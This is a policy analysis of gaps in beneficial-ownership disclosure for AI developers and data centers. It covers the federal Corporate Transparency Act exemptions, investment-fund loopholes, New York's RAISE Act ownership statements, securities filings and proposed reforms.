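The Act allows the Treasury to exempt further classes of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary must agree. They agreed to this exemption, which remains in force for now. The Treasury can argue that the Act sets no limit on the size of an exempt class. The states reply in their complaint that "the executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership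 reporting rules*). The GAO study helps the states because it found that the interim rule included no analysis supporting the claim that the reports were not highly useful.

### What regulators know about investment funds

Even the original Act would have revealed little about the largest AI developers. Congress exempted 23 kinds of organization, mostly because another regulator already supervises them. One exemption covers any business with more than 20 full-time employees, a US office and more than $5 million a year in receipts, a test that OpenAI and Anthropic both meet. Another covers pooled investment vehicles (funds that combine many investors' money) if a regulated adviser or bank runs them.

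GAO counted 52,572 private funds whose advisers are registered with the SEC and 33,342 run by venture capital advisers, who file shorter reports. The SEC collects the name of each fund and the names of those who own or control its adviser. On the adviser's form, it also asks roughly what percentage of a fund belongs to non-US persons, but not who they are. An official could learn that foreign investors own 40 percent of a fund with shares in an AI developer, but not whether those investors are Canadian pension plans or Chinese state companies.

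Other agencies and banks hold pieces of the missing information:

| Who collects it | What they normally collect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Owners of a fund's adviser | The fund's investors |
| Internal Revenue Service | One "responsible party" for each company that applies for a tax number | All other owners |
| Banks | A company's beneficial owners when it opens an account | The investors in most funds, and companies that use no US bank |
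| Most states | A corporation's directors or officers | Its shareholders |
| Delaware | A corporation's directors or officers, but no members or managers of a limited liability company (LLC) | Everyone behind an LLC |

Delaware requires the agent who forms a company to verify the customer's identity and keep a contact person on file. Investigators can question that person, but the contact may be a lawyer who owns no part of the company.

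The Treasury found risks in funds in a 2024 assessment, which showed that suspicious activity reports mentioned SEC-registered advisers to private funds twice as often as other registered advisers. FinCEN then wrote a rule requiring many advisers to guard against money laundering, but has postponed it until 2028. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gaps left by the 2025 exemption. The Treasury disagreed, saying that reports from domestic companies were not useful enough to justify the burden.

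A fund can also hide who owns a data center. Open Ownership cites a 2018 case in which a private fund obscured a Russian oligarch's interest in a company that handled voting data. The company, ByteGrid, hosted Maryland's voter registration system. State officials learned from the FBI that Vladimir Potanin was the largest investor in the fund that backed ByteGrid. They reported no sign of a breach, but they had chosen the company without knowing who funded it. Because the original Act exempted pooled investment vehicles, it might not have revealed Potanin's name.

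### A Delaware company with a Cayman owner

Suppose a businessman in Shanghai supplies 60 percent of the money in a Cayman Islands fund. The fund owns all of a Delaware LLC, which buys 4 percent of an AI start-up in New York. His economic share of the start-up is

0.60 × 4 = 2.4 percent.

His stake in the start-up is far below 25 percent, the usual threshold for reporting an owner, so the start-up would not have to name him even without any exemptions. But he indirectly owns 60 percent of the Delaware company, and an official might hope to find him by looking up that company.

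| Register | What it would show about the Delaware company's owner |
|---|---|
| Federal, under the 2024 rules | The businessman, or only the fund's name if the fund was exempt |
| Federal, now | Nothing |
| New York | Nothing about the owner, even if the company registers there |
| EU country | Nothing, unless an EU company takes the Delaware company's place |

The 2024 rules allowed a company to report an exempt fund's name in place of any person who owned the company only through that fund. So if a regulated adviser ran the Cayman fund, the businessman could have stayed off the register even before the 2025 exemption.

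Today the fund itself would have to report only if it registered to do business in a US state. Even then, it would name at most one foreigner with substantial control, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. This person would normally be someone who runs the fund, not the investor with 60 percent of the money. If Americans run the fund, it would name nobody.

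New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Legislators intended it to cover LLCs formed in New York or registered to do business there, but it borrows the federal definition of a reporting company. When FinCEN narrowed that definition, it narrowed the state law too, so only LLCs formed in another country now have to report. The Delaware company is outside the law, and so is the Cayman fund if it is a limited partnership, as many funds are. The legislature passed a bill to restore the wider coverage, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. If the states win their lawsuit against the Treasury, New York's law would presumably expand again without a new vote. A reporter still could not search the New York register, because it is for government use.

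EU registers do not list a Delaware company that only buys shares in New York. If the fund used a Dutch company instead, that company would have to trace its ownership through the fund and report the businessman. But if he had supplied only 20 percent of the fund's money and had no control over the fund, the Dutch company would normally report someone who did control it, or one of the Dutch company's own senior managers if no such person could be found.

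In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened beneficial ownership registers to the public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries closed their registers within days. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a "legitimate interest" and gave member states until July 10, 2026 to put it into law. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups qualify if their work is connected with fighting money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing. A reporter investigating a lawful Chinese stake in an AI company might find that connection harder to show.

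The businessman's name may also be on file in the Cayman Islands, whose register is closed to the general public. But a fund supervised by the Cayman financial regulator can list a licensed administrator's contact details instead of its owners. An American official would then have to ask the Cayman authorities to get the name from the administrator, which takes time and requires a reason to suspect the fund.

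### Cost and privacy

Opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act emphasize its cost to businesses that pose no danger. West Virginia Record's *McCuskey leads multistate coalition supporting challenge to CTA* (2025) cites a FinCEN estimate of nearly $30 billion and more than 150 million hours in the first two years. Divided among 32.6 million companies, that is

$30 billion ÷ 32.6 million = about $920 each,

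and between four and five hours of work. The average is misleading, however, because FinCEN expected a company with a simple ownership structure to spend only about $85 on its first report and one with a complex structure to spend about $2,600. The companies that cost the most to report on are also the ones in which an owner is easiest to hide.

Open Ownership argues that the Treasury could have reduced the burden by giving simple companies shorter forms and using information the government already holds. The Treasury could also have chosen a narrower exemption that required American companies to report only when a foreigner owned or controlled them. Most small businesses would then have had nothing to file, although a dishonest owner could still have claimed to be American.

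The privacy objection is that the Act treats ordinary people as suspects. Center for Individual Rights' *Small business owners ask Supreme Court to hear challenge to Orwellian law* says that tens of millions of owners who are not under suspicion, including those of a family dairy, must hand over personal details. Criminals could also steal the data. These drawbacks are real, but they are smaller for a closed register than for the public ones the EU court objected to.

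Closing a register to the public also makes it harder for reporters to trace hidden owners. Reporters used China's corporate register to trace Canyon Bridge's money to the Chinese state. If only police had been allowed to search that register, the public might not have learned of the connection until CFIUS asked about it.

### Evidence that registers expose owners

The Treasury narrowed the US register while it was still too new and incomplete to prove useful. In a pilot program that lasted about six months or less in 2024, 100 staff at four federal agencies ran 1,700 searches, according to Open Ownership, although fewer than a fifth of the expected companies had reported. The searches are evidence of demand, but it is unclear from their number how many identified a hidden owner. Law enforcement officials had also told GAO that some investigations stopped because they could not find out who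 owned a business.

Older European registers provide better evidence. In 2021, *Le Monde* and other news organizations copied Luxembourg's register, which was then public, and used it to identify companies owned by people with links to organized crime. But Transparency International, an anticorruption group, found that most of Luxembourg's private investment funds had declared no beneficial owner. Fund investors often hold less than 25 percent each, so an empty entry can be lawful. Even with a working register, the investors behind a fund with shares in an AI company could easily remain unnamed.

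Britain's experience suggests that a register can deter people who want secrecy. Money launderers had favored a type of firm called the Scottish limited partnership. After these firms had to name their owners, the number of new ones fell by about 80 percent from its peak, the campaign group Global Witness reported in *The Companies We Keep* (2018). Some of their users may have switched to another kind of company or another country.

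Global Witness found thousands of listed owners under the age of two in the British register, including one who had not yet been born. Some entries were presumably typing errors, but for years nobody had checked them. Britain has since given its registrar powers to question and reject filings, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities.

Identity checks catch invented people but not nominees, because nominees are real people with their own passports. Open Ownership warns that the American exemption makes US citizens especially useful as nominees, since foreign companies no longer have to report them. It also describes a credit card fraud that involved more than 70 companies, some set up in victims' names without their knowledge. A register that did not check its entries would have listed those victims as owners.

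Britain's separate register for foreign companies that own land is a closer guide to what a register could reveal about who owns data center buildings. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) could not find the beneficial owners of about 70 percent of the properties held through overseas shell companies. Some companies had not filed, while others had filed information that was incomplete or legally kept private, especially about trusts. Officials can see more than the researchers could, but the gaps show that requiring companies to file does not ensure that their owners are identified.

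Supporters of the US Act sometimes overstate its reach. Washington Examiner's *The dangerous national security shell company game* (2026), an opinion article by Josh Birenbaum of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes three shell companies with hidden Chinese owners. Two are the buyers in the Wright USA and Lattice cases, and the third is a Missouri company that bought a trailer park beside a base for stealth bombers. Birenbaum concedes that the Act would not cover the Bermuda company that bought Wright USA. Canyon Bridge, the buyer in the Lattice case, might have qualified for one of the exemptions for funds and their advisers. Of the three, the Missouri company is most clearly the kind of buyer the original Act was written to expose, but under the Treasury's final rule it would not have to report anything.

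## Ownership disclosure rules for AI developers and data centers

General company registers exempt the largest AI developers, and CFIUS keeps what it learns about investors confidential. A new state law requires developers to disclose who owns them. A bill in Congress would require data centers to disclose a good deal of information, but not who owns them.

### Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law

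Starting January 1, 2027, the largest AI developers will have to tell a New York state office who their main owners are. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Legislature, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). It is part of the RAISE Act, which mostly concerns safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

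Section 1428 applies to "large frontier developers". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Foreign developers, including Chinese ones, would also have to file if they met both tests and offered their models in New York.

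What a developer must disclose about its owners depends on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange:

- A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years.
- A publicly traded developer must list only those who own 50 percent or more when it files.

The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or anything material in the statement changes. The section sets no deadline in days for reporting a change.

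A developer that files nothing, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The state attorney general may also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a document the act requires, and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums would not deter a large developer with a strong reason to hide an owner. Section 1428 also bars developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. An order enforcing that ban would harm a developer far more than the fines, but the section provides only for fines.

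It is unclear whether the public will see the owners' names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details in their statements. The section does not mention publishing the lists of owners. The legislature may have excluded contact details because it expected the office to publish other parts of the statements, but the office could meet its duty by publishing only the developers' names.

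A reporter could request the statements under the state's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and some risk assessments from that law, but not ownership statements. A developer could still object that its statement contains confidential business information. The office could settle the matter by regulation, since it may add "reporting or publication requirements", as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. The Trump administration wants a single federal AI law instead of state ones, and such a law could override section 1428.

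### How a stock listing shrinks the New York filing

Anthropic and SpaceX both went public in 2026, while OpenAI is still private. Section 1428 will therefore require much more from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

| Developer | Expected status on January 1, 2027 | Owners it must list | Probable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank |
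| Anthropic | Publicly traded | 50 percent or more | The founders' company, or nobody |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, which is publicly traded | Unclear | SpaceX, and perhaps Elon Musk and others |

The OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls the company), Microsoft and SoftBank each held well over 5 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. MGX will probably not appear in OpenAI's statement, because the shares that it, Coatue and Thrive bought in spring 2026 together came to only about 1.2 percent.

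Even this list may not last long. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027. After that, its next statement would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Going public might itself count as a material change that requires a new statement.

Anthropic's ownership list under New York's RAISE Act will have one name or none, depending on the meaning of "beneficially own" and "interest", which the Act does not define. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the general vote but no claim on profits. Anthropic must name that company if votes count as an interest, but has nobody to name if only a claim on Anthropic's value counts. Amazon and Google will not appear under either reading. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status based on who has more than half the votes for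 directors. This supports counting votes, but New York does not have to follow Nasdaq.

Publicly traded developers do not have to name former owners, so going public also exempted Anthropic from doing so. If it had stayed private, it would have had to list FTX, which held about 8 percent of the company until 2024.

Section 1428 does not make clear which ownership rule applies to xAI. The 5 percent rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, and the 50 percent rule applies if either is publicly traded. If xAI is still a separate company, it is privately held by SpaceX, which is publicly traded, so both rules apply on a literal reading. The legislature probably meant the 50 percent rule to apply when the parent is publicly traded, since otherwise subsidiaries of companies such as Google would have to file the longer list required by the 5 percent rule.

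### What federal securities law reveals

Federal law already requires publicly traded companies to disclose their large shareholders. Without that requirement, the 50 percent rule would be hard to justify. A US prospectus must include a table of everyone known to own more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, along with the holdings of directors and top executives. Most holders of 5 percent or less do not appear, so Allocations, a company that sets up SPVs, exaggerated when it told readers before Anthropic's listing that this table is where "the real cap table finally becomes visible".

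The state funds that invested in Anthropic probably all fall below the line. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's 14.6 percent is 1.94 billion shares, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total. If about 30 percent of those have no vote, then 5 percent of the voting class is

0.05 × 0.70 × 13.3 billion = about 466 million shares,

which is 3.5 percent of the company and was worth about $39 billion at the listing price. To reach that level, a fund would have had to buy about a fifth of each of Anthropic's last three private rounds, at a cost of about $21 billion.

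Singapore's GIC is the state fund most likely to have come close to 5 percent. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to keep its stake after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). But a fifth of the May 2026 round would have cost $13 billion. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of that round, according to the announcement republished by GIC (2026), so GIC would have had to supply more than a quarter of the remaining $50 billion. That is possible but unlikely, since the round had more than two dozen other named investors. MGX, Temasek and Qatar's QIA had less prominent roles and are even less likely to have reached 5 percent.

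Investors also have to file their own reports after a company lists. An investor whose stake passes 5 percent of a class of voting shares and who wants to influence the company must report within five business days. The report must disclose where the investor's money came from, what it intends to do and any agreements it has about the shares. Passive investors file a shorter form.

Form 13F could reveal much smaller stakes, because it has no percentage threshold. Investment managers that operate in US markets and hold at least $100 million of US-listed stock must publish those holdings every quarter. GIC, Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala have all filed the form for other stocks. The reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027 and should show any publicly traded Anthropic shares these managers hold, even a stake of 0.1 percent. But a manager can ask the SEC to keep a holding confidential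 for a time, and the form does not list the limited partners whose money a fund invests.

Federal filings may therefore reveal more to the public about state funds' stakes in Anthropic than New York's law does about MGX's stake in OpenAI.

### Three investments that could escape disclosure

Federal and New York rules both depend heavily on percentages and on the meaning of beneficial ownership. The table compares how they would treat three hypothetical foreign investments.

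| Investment | New York's rule for a private developer | Federal rules for a publicly traded developer |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with 4.9 percent | No disclosure | Missing from the 5 percent table, but perhaps on Form 13F |
| One investor behind three funds with 3 percent each | Depends on the meaning of "beneficially own" | Disclosure if the investor can vote or sell the shares |
| A lender with vetoes and no shares | No disclosure | Missing from the table, but the company must usually publish an important loan contract |

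At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought this autumn, a 4.9 percent stake would be worth about $61 billion. A foreign state could hold that stake and a seat on OpenAI's board without appearing on the New York list.

The three funds together own 9 percent of the developer. If New York traces the money to its source, an investor who supplied all of it owns 9 percent, and the developer must list that investor. If the state office instead uses the test from securities law, an investor with no power to vote or sell the shares is not a beneficial owner. Each fund's manager has only 3 percent, so the list would not include the managers either.

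The RAISE Act partly addresses this, because its definition of a "person" includes a group "acting in concert". If the three funds coordinated their decisions, the office could treat them as one owner with 9 percent, but it would need evidence that they had. The developer might not know that the same investor was behind all three. Section 1428 penalizes false information but does not expressly require a developer to ask its shareholders whose money they invest. The office could fix both problems by defining beneficial ownership and requiring developers to ask.

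The same definition could let some former state owners escape disclosure. It covers companies, partnerships and "any other nongovernmental organization". A private developer must list current owners that are "persons or entities", but only "persons" among its former owners. QIA is a government body, so a developer might argue that it need not name QIA once QIA has sold its shares. A court might well reject such a literal reading.

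Suppose a foreign bank lends a developer $20 billion in return for vetoes over its budget and its choice of chief executive. Disclosures under Section 1428 cover ownership, so the bank would not appear in them. If the developer were publicly traded, it would usually have to file the loan agreement with the SEC, though it could black out some terms.

Loans that can turn into shares are harder to classify. For example, Amazon's notes from Anthropic convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing, according to Lichtenberg. Unlike federal securities law, the RAISE Act has no rule on when to count the shares that a loan could become.

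### Senator Warner's data center bill

Section 1428 covers the owners of AI developers, not those of the data centers they use. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed extensive reporting by data centers in the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), but the bill would not require them to disclose their owners.

The bill covers data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 25 megawatts is enough for about 16,700 chips. A smaller site could fall outside the bill and still hold many times the roughly 760 H100s that count as significant computing power under the November 2026 export rule.

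The bill would require operators to file estimates 180 days before opening and a report every year afterward. They would have to disclose their monthly water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions, backup generators, and the length and size of their power contracts. Federal agencies would publish the results. The bill would also end bonus depreciation, a tax break, for most AI data centers.

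An operator would face a fine of up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to. A data center that hid its water use could therefore pay 100 times what an AI developer would pay New York's office for hiding an owner.

The bill would override nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that stop anyone from giving the required information to the federal agencies or a participating state. That would help towns like those in Louisiana, where officials had signed NDAs about planned data centers. But the bill would leave NDAs in force for information it does not require, so developers could still use one to hide the owner.

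The operator has the duty to report. For Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, Meta would file the report and would not have to mention the Blue Owl funds that own 80 percent of the campus.

Congress could add the owner, its ultimate parent and any investment by a foreign government to the annual report. The filing made before a data center opens would be especially useful, because CFIUS generally cannot review a foreign investor's construction of a new one. The energy and environment agencies that receive the reports have little experience tracing owners, so they would need to pass the names to the Treasury.

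### Proposals for fuller disclosure

New York could strengthen its law by lowering the threshold for private developers from 5 percent to 1 percent. For a developer valued at $1.25 trillion, the smallest stake that must be listed would fall from $62.5 billion to $12.5 billion. Developers could object to the work of tracing many harmless investors, such as pension funds. But at most 100 separate holders can each own 1 percent of a company, and a developer that raises tens of billions of dollars can afford to question 100 investors.

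A lower threshold would still miss most stakes of the kind found in SpaceX's funds. The largest investment in those funds from an address in China, Hong Kong or Russia would have bought only about 0.12 percent of the company. Legislators could remove the threshold for foreign governments and require a developer to disclose any government stake it knew about or could discover by asking its investors. Disclosure might bring unwelcome publicity to a passive fund with a tiny stake, but it would otherwise do the fund's government little harm.

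Disclosing investors' rights would address influence more directly than lowering the ownership threshold. A rule could require developers to name anyone who can appoint a director, attend board meetings, veto a major decision or receive technical information, whether or not they own shares. This would include a foreign lender with veto rights. CFIUS's rules already describe many of these rights, so developers would not have to guess what to report.

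Companies would object that publishing the terms of investors' contracts would reveal commercial secrets, and that each new investor would demand the best terms given to anyone else. Regulators could address much of this objection by publishing only the type of right and keeping the contract confidential. The public would then know that a foreign fund had a veto but might not know which decisions it covered. The disclosure rule would also miss an unwritten promise to consult an investor before a decision.

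The US government could also ask for ownership information when a data center needs an export license for advanced chips, because it can refuse the license. The Commerce Department already requires applicants for some licenses to list certain remote users. It could also require the names of the data center's beneficial owners, its main lenders and anyone who can replace the operator.

Chip sellers would warn that more questions would delay sales and drive buyers toward Chinese suppliers. This worry is reasonable for small orders, but a buyer spending billions of dollars can compile such a list while it negotiates the purchase. It would also have reason to answer honestly, because it could lose access to future chips if it made a false statement. But the proposal would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and the public would learn nothing from the license applications because they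 are confidential.

A broader proposal is to publish who can make or stop a company's most important decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI developers, and those who fund, regulate or use their systems, to answer three questions publicly:

- Who inside the organization can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
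- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system, which someone must already have used or tested. The proposal concerns AI safety rather than foreign ownership, but it could help with both. A developer's answers might reveal that it needs an investor's consent to sell a research division. A state fund's answers could identify the official who approves its investments. None of the funds' announcements about AI developers identifies that official.

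A developer that published first would invite criticism that rivals avoided by not publishing. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the developer would be at some disadvantage, but reply that it would reveal how it makes decisions rather than how its technology works, and would not have to slow down. A foreign intelligence service could also use the names to choose whom to pressure. The proposal limits this danger by keeping the names of internal critics from the public. The decision makers it would publish are mostly senior executives, whose identities are seldom secret.

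A published list of formal powers could also mislead, because it would not show a chief executive quietly deferring to a large investor. The proposal partly addresses this by including a count of decisions that changed after someone objected. The count would distinguish an unused veto from one that had changed ten decisions, but an investor whose wishes managers anticipate might never need to object.

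In the paper's review of 50 older safeguards, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others, which suggests that one developer could usefully start alone. But if the 50 are mostly safeguards that lasted, they reveal little about how many similar rules died out because nobody else adopted them.
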